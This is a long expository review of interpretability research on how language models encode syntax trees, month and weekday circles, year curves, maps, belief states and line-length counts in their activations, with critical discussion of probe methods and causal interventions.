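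French puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it, so Chi and colleagues used it to test whether the shared subspace depends on word order. They trained probes on languages that nearly always put adjectives first, such as English and German. On average, these probes recovered 84% of French adjective-noun links when the adjective came first and 86% when it came second. Simple word-order patterns therefore cannot explain this part of the transfer.

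Chi and colleagues also subtracted each word's vector from its head's vector and plotted the differences with t-SNE. Differences for the same grammatical relation clustered together across languages, even though the researchers had trained the probe only on distances. Because t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, the idea that directions encode relations needed a more direct test.

### Reading the relation from the angle

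The structural probe cannot distinguish "dogs chase cats" from "cats chase dogs", because the distances between words are the same in both. But in the earlier example, the step from "chase" to "dogs" is (1, 0) and the step to "cats" is (0, 1). If the step from a verb to its subject always pointed in the first direction and the step to its object in the second, one could tell from the directions who chases whom.

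Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, built a polar probe to look for such a code. The probe is still a single matrix, but besides matching the distances, it is trained to give steps for the same relation a cosine near 1 and steps for different relations a cosine near 0. To identify a new link, the probe compares the link's step with the average step for each relation. The closest match gives the relation, and the sign of the cosine shows which word is the head.

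Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how well cosines separated pairs of links with the same relation from pairs with different relations. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, the polar probe scored 95%. The structural probe scored 74% and the raw activations 80%, probably because word classes such as nouns and verbs already form clusters. A polar probe trained on a model with random weights scored 50%, so the probe's matrix could not create the pattern by itself.

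A stricter score counts a link only if the probe gets both words, the direction and the relation right. At layer 16, the probe scored 70.2 out of 100 on BERT-large, 60.6 on Mistral-7B and 62.9 on Llama-2-7B. BERT's score may be higher partly because it reads text in both directions, whereas the other two models fix the activation for a subject before they reach the verb. The probe worked best with 128 dimensions.

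The polar probe cannot meet both of its aims exactly. In "the dogs chase the cats", each "the" is one step from its noun in the same direction. The squared distance between the two instances of "the" is therefore the same as that between the two nouns, which is 2, even though the two instances of "the" are four links apart in the tree. The polar probe still recovered about as many links as the structural probe. A spanning tree depends mainly on the shortest distances, so errors like this one often don't change which links are recovered.

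### Is the subspace flat?

All these probes use ordinary Euclidean geometry. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) tries hyperbolic space instead, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. The number of nodes in a branching tree also grows exponentially with depth, so a tree fits in a hyperbolic space with few dimensions.

With 64 dimensions, the hyperbolic probe recovered 85.9% of links from BERT-large, compared with 81.7% for the structural probe. It did slightly worse than the structural probe on ELMo's non-contextual word vectors (25.8% against 26.8%), which suggests that it was not simply learning the grammar itself. Its advantage was greater for long sentences and when the probe had few dimensions. This could be because BERT's own geometry is curved, a possibility Chen and colleagues raise, or because hyperbolic distance makes deep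 trees easier to fit.

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, kept the matrix *B* but passed the distance through a curve. The square of their new distance is

2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

This added no parameters and raised the share of recovered links in all six languages White and colleagues tested. The share rose from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. They conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly, and they point out that the formula resembles the one for attention.

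That conclusion does not follow from the scores. The new distance always increases when the old one does, so both rank the pairs of words in the same order, and the spanning tree depends only on this ranking. With the same *B*, the two distances therefore give exactly the same tree, so the improvement must come from a better *B*. The likely cause, according to White and colleagues, is that the curve levels off for distant words, so training concentrates on nearby ones. This objection does not apply to the hyperbolic result, because hyperbolic distance also depends on how far each point is from the centre.

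### Smaller subspaces for simpler properties

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, looked for the smallest subspace that is enough for each of three tasks simpler than recovering all the distances in a tree. For each number of dimensions, they trained a projection together with a small neural network that made the predictions. They chose the smallest number of dimensions that came within five percentage points of the best accuracy. As a control, they repeated the search with arbitrary labels.

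| Task, at layer 8 of BERT-base | Accuracy and dimensions | With arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Name a word's part of speech | 88% in 7 | 75% in 256 |
| Name the relation between two linked words | 90% in 5 | 25% in 64 |
| Find a word's head | 81% in 13 | 71% in 12 |

The contrast with the control is large for parts of speech and relations, but for head-finding the arbitrary version of the task needed no more dimensions than the real one. Hernandez and Andreas think this control was too easy because it had only three labels. Either way, the 13-dimension result is not evidence of a special subspace for finding heads.

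The subspaces were sometimes nested. In many layers, the researchers could distinguish types of verb using about half of the dimensions they needed to distinguish all parts of speech. The subspaces did not line up with individual coordinates. When the researchers kept whole coordinates instead, they needed more than half of the 768 to preserve part-of-speech accuracy.

### Grammar without meaning

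A probe might recover syntax trees partly from meaning. "Dogs" and "chase" often occur together as subject and verb, so a probe could link them without detecting any grammar. Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" avoids this problem because readers can parse "the slithy toves" without knowing what a tove is.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, applied the same idea. They replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in ordinary test sentences with invented words that had the right endings, which left the syntax trees unchanged. They trained two probes, the structural probe and a perceptron probe, on BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa representations of normal sentences, then tested them on the nonsense sentences. The perceptron probe learned the same kind of distances as the structural probe but was trained directly on whether the resulting spanning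 tree was correct.

The perceptron probe recovered 15.4 percentage points fewer links on average, though it still beat every baseline. For BERT, it beat a probe given only fixed word vectors and positions by 20.4 points. The structural probe did worse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most typical tree for the sentence's length.

| Model | Lead in correlation, normal words | Lead in correlation, nonsense words |
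|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 |

With GPT-2, the structural probe's correlation on nonsense sentences was 0.580, just below the 0.584 from joining neighbouring words. These results show that the probes use meaning, but not that the models lack grammar. The probes were trained on normal sentences, where using meaning helps, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not have enough invented words to train new probes on nonsense. Most of the invented words were also new to the models, so the activations for these words may have been unusual in other ways.

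The leads on normal text are small. An undirected tree over five words has only 125 possible forms, and some are far more common than others. A guess based only on sentence length comes close to a correlation of 0.8, so a score that high is weaker evidence of grammar than it may seem.

Coenen and colleagues suggested that BERT keeps syntax and word senses in separate, roughly perpendicular subspaces. They multiplied the two probe matrices and found that the product's singular values (the amounts by which a matrix stretches different directions) fell to zero faster than those of either matrix alone. But this often happens even when the subspaces overlap. The drop on nonsense words is a reason to doubt that the structural probe's subspace contains only grammar.

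### Long links and distracting nouns

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues tested the structural and polar probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using natural text and 80,000 artificial sentences. They varied one property of the sentences at a time and checked whether the probes still linked the verb to its subject.

Distance in the text had the largest effect. Adding adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", separates the subject from the verb without adding another noun. Separating them by three words cut accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Depth also mattered, and in natural sentences the probes did no better than distances between raw activations once a link was ten levels down the tree.

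Even one distracting noun could cause errors in the polar probe. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", it tended to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet". It made more errors when both nouns were singular or both plural, so that either could have been the subject. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the problem was somewhat milder in BERT, where attention runs in both directions. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* had shown that subjects and verbs stayed close in BERT-large despite several nouns in between, but only in four example sentences.

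How predictable a word was in its context made almost no difference. This is compatible with the nonsense-word results, because invented words lack the familiar meaning and part of speech that even an unexpected real word has.

The failures may come from the probes, since most links in their training sentences join neighbouring words. They may also come from the models, or from a curved representation that a linear probe distorts. Even so, the probes recovered links far more accurately than raw activations or word order did.

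A study from 2026 finds that activations contain grammatical distinctions missing from the trees used in training. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They then compared three kinds of question:

- What did she see him eat?
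- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

The pronoun and the final verb are one link apart in all three trees, but compared with the first question, the probe placed them farther apart in the second and closer together in the third. This happened at most layers of every model. The probe had learned only from tree distances, which are the same in all three cases, so the difference must come from the activations.

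Differences in length cannot explain the pattern, because "he" and "ate" are as close in the text as "him" and "eat". Chen and Chin argue that the pattern fits a theory associated with Noam Chomsky, in which speakers build sentences in units called phases, and words within a completed phase belong more closely together. The effects were modest, about 5 to 20% of the distance in the first question.

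### Does changing the grammar change the output?

A model might have this subspace but predict words without using it, because it could get the same information from attention. Coenen and colleagues gave a linear classifier only the attention weights between two words, from every layer of BERT. The classifier was 85.8% accurate at telling whether the words were grammatically linked, compared with 50% for guessing.

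In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) tested whether BERT uses the information that the probes detect. They gave it sentences with one word missing and two possible trees, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ... falling". The missing word should be "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" starts a new clause. They adjusted the activations in small steps until a probe's prediction matched one of the two trees, then ran the remaining layers. Only the probe guided the adjustments, not BERT's output, so nothing forced BERT's prediction to shift toward the word that fit that tree.

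The standard BERT model shifted its predictions in ways that fitted the new tree, but a version trained to answer questions did not. The question-answering model read sentences such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope" and had to say who had the telescope. Probes could also read trees accurately from this model, but it apparently didn't use that syntax in this task. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) adds that the effects Tucker and colleagues found were not robust across models or probes.

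Hernandez and Andreas removed information instead of changing it. In sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay", they hid either the subject or the main verb and edited BERT's final activation for the gap. Removing the four dimensions that distinguish types of noun greatly reduced BERT's confidence about whether the missing subject should be "author" or "authors", but barely affected its choice of verb. Removing the three dimensions that distinguish types of verb greatly reduced its confidence about the verb, but barely affected its choice of subject. BERT still predicted the right part of speech for the gap. The total probability it gave to nouns in the subject position fell only from 0.85 to 0.82, and the probability it gave to verbs in the verb position fell from 0.54 to 0.50.

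These effects are selective, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. But the edited dimensions concern word forms such as singular and plural, not distances in a tree. The edit was also made after the last layer, when BERT's only remaining step was to turn the activation into word probabilities. The edit therefore shows that the output depends on these dimensions, but not that earlier layers use them to work out the structure of the sentence.

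If models relied on the geometry that structural probes measure, they should make more grammatical mistakes where the probes fail. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* tested this with BLiMP, a set of 67 tests in which a model should give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The probes' accuracy did not explain the models' performance. At least one model showed a statistically significant difference in average probe scores in only 26 of the tests. The probes may be too crude to reveal the connection, but a high probe score clearly does not indicate how grammatical a model's output will be.

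In their newer models, Chen and Chin also replaced the activation of the main verb, such as "expect", with that of a verb from one of the other questions, leaving the later words unchanged. In 8 of the 13 models, this moved the probe distance between the pronoun and the final verb in one direction and the distance between "what" and the pronoun in the other, as their theory predicts. The main verb's activation therefore affects how the activations of later words are arranged in these models. Chen and Chin measured the effect only in those later activations, leaving open whether the models' predictions depend on it.

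*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) provides more direct evidence about output. It describes the geometry differently, approximating a network's internal vectors as sums of parts that each combine an item, such as a word, with its role in the sequence. Editing one part should then change the output predictably. Roles based only on word order approximated the vectors reasonably well, so the edits might have worked by moving words to new positions without any grammar. Experiments on turning active sentences into passive ones and on changing verb forms ruled this out, because edits that followed sentence structure usually produced the intended output, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed.

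## Why do months form a circle and years a curve?

Months repeat in a cycle, and years run in one direction. In several language models, the activations for the months form a closed loop and those for the years form an open curve. Researchers first found these shapes in trained models and have since derived them from how often words appear near each other in text.

### Circles for weekdays and months

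In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need more than one direction. A circle qualifies because its two coordinates constrain each other. For example, a point at the far right of a circle has to be halfway up. A pair of independent properties doesn't qualify, because each can have its own direction.

Engels and colleagues started from sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Training penalises an autoencoder for each direction it uses at once, so it tends to cover a circle with many similar directions instead of two perpendicular ones. They therefore grouped directions with high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored how hard each result was to split into simpler features. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the weekday group ranked 9th, twentieth-century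 years 15th and months 28th. PCA plots showed the weekdays and months in order around a circle. The circle was usually in the second and third components, because the first measured how strongly the whole group was active.

To test whether models use the circles, researchers wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly.

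They then trained a probe to map each activation for a weekday name to a point on a circle, with the seven days evenly spaced. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point in the plane of the circle and replaced the part of the activation outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with the one for "Thursday". In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and concluded that the angle encodes the day.

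Engels and colleagues also reported that the time of day shifts the angle on the circle. At layer 30 of Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" did, and the late phrase lay closer to Tuesday. This suggests that the circle can represent times between the named days. But the evidence is only a plot, and they did not test whether later layers use such a point as a time of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) has since re-examined the activations between weekdays.

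Two-dimensional plots hide part of these shapes. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted Mistral's weekdays and months in three dimensions and found that the loops also bend up and down. For the twentieth-century years in GPT-2, they measured positions along the curve, which matched calendar order with a rank correlation above 0.99. They suggest that bending is useful because it lets a linear projection recover more than the year, which is all it could recover from a straight line. If the curve bends through extra dimensions, a projection can also recover quantities such as how close a year is to the middle of the century.

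### Maps and timelines

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama-2 models represent where places are and when events happened. They gave the models tens of thousands of names and trained linear probes to predict each place's coordinates or each event's date from the activation of the name's last token. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation that a probe explains for names it was not trained on. In the 70-billion-parameter model, R² was 0.91 for places worldwide, 0.84 for the death years of historical figures and 0.75 for the dates of news headlines, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. Small neural networks used as probes did hardly better than the linear ones.

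Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the map might come from the probe rather than the model. If the model represented only which country a place is in, the probe could still learn each country's coordinates from the training labels. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the training data. For a place in a left-out country, the probe's predictions for 16% of other places fell closer to the true location than its prediction for the place itself, compared with 7% when the country was in the training data and 50% for random guesses. The probe tended to put left-out countries in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location.

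"Language Models Represent Space and Time" also reports single neurons that tracked location or date. Fixing the value of one such neuron in Llama-2-7B changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. A date-related neuron can therefore affect the output, but this experiment doesn't show that the model uses the whole timeline the probe recovered.

### Choosing among candidate shapes

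A probe for a circle cannot tell whether a line or a set of clusters would fit better. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, introduced a method for comparing such candidates. The researcher labels each activation, for example with a date from 0 (1 January) to 1 (31 December), and writes down the distances that each candidate shape implies. For labels that differ by δ:

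- On a line, the distance is δ.
- On a circle, it is 2 sin(π × the smaller of δ and 1 − δ).
- For clusters, it is 0 if the labels are the same and 1 otherwise.

A date in early December with the label 0.92 is 0.92 from 1 January on the line but only 0.50 from it on the circle, where the largest distance is 2. For each shape, the method learns a linear projection into three dimensions that reproduces these distances as closely as possible. It then computes the "stress", the sum of the squared errors in distance divided by the sum of the squared target distances, on activations left out of the fitting. The method selects the shape with the lowest stress, provided that statistical tests distinguish it from the others.

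Tiblias and colleagues applied this to prompts about three people, such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", followed by an unfinished sentence about one of them. When that sentence was "The first person that took a bus was", a circle best fitted the activations at the end of the prompt. When it was about a season instead, clusters fitted best, so the shape can depend on the question as well as the concept. Durations from a day to four years fitted a line on which equal steps represent equal ratios, though the researchers had spaced the durations that way in their prompts.

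The stress scores were often so close that the researchers needed hundreds of resampled datasets to choose the best-fitting shape, and the method can only compare shapes that someone has proposed. Adding noise to the subspaces the method found, even two-dimensional ones, made Llama-3.2-3B less accurate, while the same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore depends on information in these subspaces, but noise destroys that information however it is arranged, so the test cannot show that the circular arrangement matters.

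### From word counts to a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the shapes from the statistics of text. They begin with word vectors of the word2vec kind, which depend only on how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words *i* and *j* together within a short stretch of text, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their separate probabilities. Each pair of words has an entry in a table:

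Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Each pair of words has an entry in a table, which is 0 if the words co-occur as often as chance predicts and positive if they co-occur more often. Training makes the dot product of two word vectors approximate their entry. As a result, each coordinate of the vectors, taken across all words, is an eigenvector of the table multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

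In the table for months built from English Wikipedia, the entry for a pair of months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the calendar, so January and February have about the same entry as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. Each row of the table is then the row above shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such table are sine and cosine waves.

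Four seasons are enough to show how this works. Suppose that each season has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.4 with the two adjacent seasons and 0.1 with the opposite one. Multiplying the table by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for winter, 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for spring, −0.9 for summer and 0 for autumn. That is the same pattern multiplied by 0.9, so it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. The full set is:

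| Pattern over winter, spring, summer, autumn | Eigenvalue | Waves per year |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.9 | 0 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.9 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.9 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.3 | 2 |

The constant pattern gives every season the same coordinate, which PCA removes when it subtracts the mean. The two patterns with one wave per year are a cosine and a sine. Scaled to length 1 and multiplied by √0.9, they put winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67), so the seasons lie on a circle of radius 0.67. The last pattern adds a third coordinate, 0.27 for winter and summer and −0.27 for spring and autumn, so the circle rises and falls twice, like the edge of a saddle.

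Twelve months allow more waves, with periods of a year, six months, four months and so on. The similarity between two months falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them, so slower waves have larger eigenvalues. The first two principal components therefore show a circle, and the ripples appear only in later ones. This accounts for the ripples that Modell and colleagues saw in three dimensions. They proposed that the ripples exist because they help the model compute, but under this explanation the ripples would appear even if nothing used them.

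The proof covers word vectors but not transformers, though the predicted shapes have also been observed in transformer activations, such as those of Gemma 2 2B. "May" is out of place among the word vectors because it is also a verb. In Gemma, the context in the prompt makes clear that it is a month, and the loop of months becomes rounder from layer to layer.

### Why the years do not close

Years have no wrap-around, so the first and last are the least similar pair. Take four decades whose similarity halves with each step, from 1 for a decade with itself to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. After centring, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.56 and 0.38, and the coordinates are:

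| Decade | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920s | −0.63 | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| 1930s | −0.32 | −0.38 | 0.39 |
| 1940s | 0.32 | −0.38 | −0.39 |
| 1950s | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The first component orders the years from early to late, and the second separates the years at both ends from those in the middle. Plotted against each other, the two components form an open U. Karkada and colleagues proved that for many evenly spaced years the coordinates are again waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. Wikipedia word vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curves.

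The result also explains why linear probes can recover dates and locations so easily. A sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line, so a weighted sum of the coordinates can approximate the year, and each added wave reduces the error.

These are nearly the same curves that PCA produces from a random walk, and in one limit they are identical. In the random walk's table of dot products, the entry for the positions after *s* and *t* steps is the smaller of *s* and *t*, which equals (*s* + *t* − |*s* − *t*|)/2. Centring removes the terms that depend on *s* or *t* alone and leaves only the part that depends on |*s* − *t*|. If the similarity of two years falls slowly with distance, it is approximately 1 minus a constant times |*s* − *t*|. Centring then gives the same table as for the random walk, up to scale, so we cannot tell from the curve's shape which process produced it.

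The causes are different, however. Neighbouring points on a random walk are close because each one starts from the last. The activations for 1951 and 1952 come from separate prompts, and the model computes neither from the other, so they must be close because of the two names and what the model learned about them in training. The curve for word vectors also has kinks at the two world wars, where the many Wikipedia articles about those years disturb the symmetry. Nothing in a random walk would produce kinks at 1914 or 1939, or a closed loop for the months.

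Part of the similarity can also come from spelling. Gemma 2 2B splits years into single digits, and its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble one another because the years end in the same two digits.

### Erasing the months' own counts

The circle does not depend only on how often months occur near other months. Karkada and colleagues simulated deleting every sentence that mentions two months by setting all 144 month-with-month entries in the table to 0, the value for chance. Word vectors with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order.

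The rest of the vocabulary still carries the information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". With 25,000 words but only 1,000 dimensions, the vectors can keep only the strongest patterns in the table, and the yearly cycle is one of them because so many words follow it. The 144 erased entries are too few to change it much. When the researchers built vectors from just the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without the month-with-month entries, they still got a circle. They did not get one when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen".

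So a model can arrange months in a circle without reading lists of them, and a researcher cannot trace the circle to a small set of sentences.

### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory from shifts along a line or cycle to any group of symmetries. A symmetry is a way of exchanging the words that leaves their co-occurrence table unchanged. The group determines the possible waves, and the text determines only how large each one is. For the months, vectors from a small Wikipedia sample matched the predicted positions with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels.

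Musical chords have a richer symmetry, because they can be moved up or down the scale and inversion exchanges major and minor chords. In 371 Bach chorales, these symmetries accounted for 82% of the variation in how often the 24 major and minor chords occur near each other. The theory predicts that the chord vectors form two interleaved circles, one for major chords and one for minor. The observed vectors matched this prediction with an average cosine of 0.98. Their order is the circle of fifths from music theory, in which neighbouring chords are seven semitones apart. A small transformer trained on chord sequences had the same arrangement.

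For the night sky, the relevant symmetry is rotation of a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed activations for 188 stars and constellations, in which Berdnikov and Liokumovich had already found a sphere. The theory predicts spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. The three slowest harmonics reproduce the sphere, and faster ones add ripples. Five of the seven models had the harmonics in the predicted order.

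The evidence that text causes this pattern is weaker. Vectors built from four stargazing guides placed objects closer to their true positions in the sky (average cosine 0.55) than to shuffled ones (0.22). But Storan and colleagues had chosen those four from 24 astronomy books because objects close together in the sky also tended to occur together in their text, which makes a sphere more likely. The theory also applies only to groups of words that have a symmetry, and the researchers acknowledge that many groups may have none.

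### Shapes that researchers predicted or set in advance

Researchers who control the training data can predict a shape before looking for it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on tokens generated by hidden Markov processes, which move between hidden states at random and emit a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can work out how probable each hidden state is. Shai and colleagues call these probabilities a belief state. When there are three hidden states, a belief state is a point in a triangle.

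One of their examples repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit. At first, the observer gives each of the three stages a probability of 1/3. If the observer sees a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random bit that happened to be 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the next token is the random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If another 1 follows, it must have been the random bit, and the next token will certainly be 0. The observer's belief has moved from the centre of the triangle to an edge and then to a corner.

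For a process called Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern with detail at every scale. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on it and fitted a linear map from the 64-dimensional residual stream to the triangle containing the belief states. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, even when the researchers fitted the map on only 20% of the data. The fractal appeared gradually during the transformer's training. When the researchers shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the mapped points collapsed to the centre, so the linear map had not created the pattern.

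Another process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if they differ. No two of its tokens are correlated, so pair counts like those in Karkada and colleagues' theory contain nothing to learn. The transformer still learned the predicted geometry, but spread over several layers. Distances between belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between their representations, whereas differences in next-token probabilities explained only 31%. Some belief states imply the same next token but different later ones, and the model represented these states differently. Statistics other than word-pair counts can therefore shape activations too. These experiments decoded the belief states but did not intervene on them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) also found a different fractal midway through the computation,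 which it attributes to limits on how attention combines earlier tokens.

A shape can also arise from a prompt, without further training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. They moved at random between neighbouring words on the grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the resulting list. As the list grew longer, the words' average activations formed the grid when plotted with PCA. The sum of squared distances between the activations of grid neighbours reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting a valid next word. Copying neighbours already seen in the list could not explain how the model's accuracy rose.

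They also put the seven weekdays on a ring in a scrambled order. The usual weekday circle remained in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model still learned to follow the new order, so the shape that accounted for the most variance in the activations was not the one the task required.

*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) explains the grids by a bias towards patterns that vary slowly from one neighbour to the next, like the slow waves behind the month circle. Attention might contribute to this by mixing in information from recent tokens. The previous token in these lists is always a grid neighbour, so mixing alone could make the activations of neighbouring words similar. However, Park, Lee and colleagues found in preliminary interventions that changing the activations along the plotted components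 affected the model's predictions.

### Word statistics and understanding

Gurnee and Tegmark presented their maps as evidence that models learn more than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" and have the basic ingredients of a world model. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested this by running their analysis on fixed word vectors. These include GloVe vectors, averaged over the words in a name, and Wikipedia2Vec, which has one vector for each Wikipedia article and so separates people or places with the same name. The table covers the names that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector.

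| Source of the vectors | R² for latitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec articles | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Fixed vectors can therefore produce a rough map and a good timeline without a network. Llama-2 places cities much more precisely, but a high R² overstates this kind of precision, since assigning every place in the full set the average position of its country would give an R² of 0.96. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every set of vectors did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. The comparison also favours the article vectors, because they come with each name already identified and the test data comes from Wikipedia.

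Barenholtz concludes that decoding alone cannot establish that a language model has a model of the world, but leaves open whether it has one. Likewise, if word counts are enough to produce a circle of months, finding one is no evidence that a language model has learned anything about the calendar beyond those counts.

But the counts reflect the calendar. "Ski" occurs near "December" because many people who write about skiing have snow in December, so a model that compresses these counts captures a real regularity, even if it learned it only from text. The explanation also doesn't cover how later layers use the circle. They might not use it at all, or they could use it to add months correctly. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B both have a circle of months, but GPT-2 answered 10 of the 144 month questions correctly and Mistral answered 125, so having the circle is not enough to do the arithmetic.

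## Does the model compute with these circles and curves?

Moving an activation along a curve can change the model's answer even if the later layers don't use the curve's shape. They could read the same information along a straight line or convert it into another form first. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) divides a geometric claim about arithmetic into four parts: a subspace, a curve inside it, the concept that accounts for the curve, and an effect on the output. Explaining a computation also requires showing what the layers do with the curve. The fullest account of this so far is of how a model determines where to end a line of text.

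### Counting characters to the end of a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width. A model receives only tokens and can't see the page, so to predict a line break it has to work out the lengths of the current line, the earlier lines and the next word. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, does this. In the paper's main example, lines wrap at 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should predict a line break first.

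The researchers removed the line breaks from prose texts and rewrapped them at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these 150 averages, which lay in order along a twisting curve. A linear probe also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so someone who used only the probe might have concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line.

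Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a line would work badly because, with 150 values on it, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the largest counts would need very long vectors. A curve through several dimensions can keep neighbours apart while all the vectors stay about the same length.

The researchers tested the six-dimensional subspace with two interventions. Removing it increased the prediction error substantially only where the next token was a line break. They then changed the apparent count in the "aluminum" example by subtracting the centroid for the original count and adding the centroid for another. Making this change within the six dimensions, in three early layers and at the last two tokens, was enough to alter whether the model ended the line.

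Certain attention heads, the units that make up each attention layer, compare the count with the line width to determine how much room is left. The width lies on its own curve at each line break. In the residual stream, the directions for matching counts and widths have a cosine of at most about 0.25. The query and key weights of a "boundary head" rotate one curve onto the other, raising the cosine to almost 1. The alignment is slightly offset, so the head attends most strongly to the previous line break when the count is a little below the width.

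A simplified version shows why a curve helps. Suppose each character is a turn of 2 degrees around a circle, so a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. If the head turns every count forward by 10 degrees, the dot product of count and width is cos(2° × (*r* − 5)), where *r* is the number of characters remaining. This is largest when *r* is 5, whatever the width. If the counts and widths were numbers on a straight line, the dot product would be their ordinary product, which keeps growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the text line.

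The score on a single circle has a broad peak. Ten characters away, it is still cos 20°, or 0.94. On a second circle that turns five times as fast, the score at that distance is cos 100°, or −0.17, so the average of the two is only 0.38. Extra dimensions therefore make the comparison sharper.

One boundary head alone cannot measure the remaining space, because its output is similar for 5 and for 17 characters. The model uses about three such heads in a layer, each with a different offset. Each head's output lies almost along a line, but their sum follows a curve in a two-dimensional subspace, with the possible amounts of remaining space evenly spaced along it. Removing this subspace again mainly affected the prediction of line breaks, and changing the activation within it to represent a different amount of remaining space changed the decision in the "aluminum" example.

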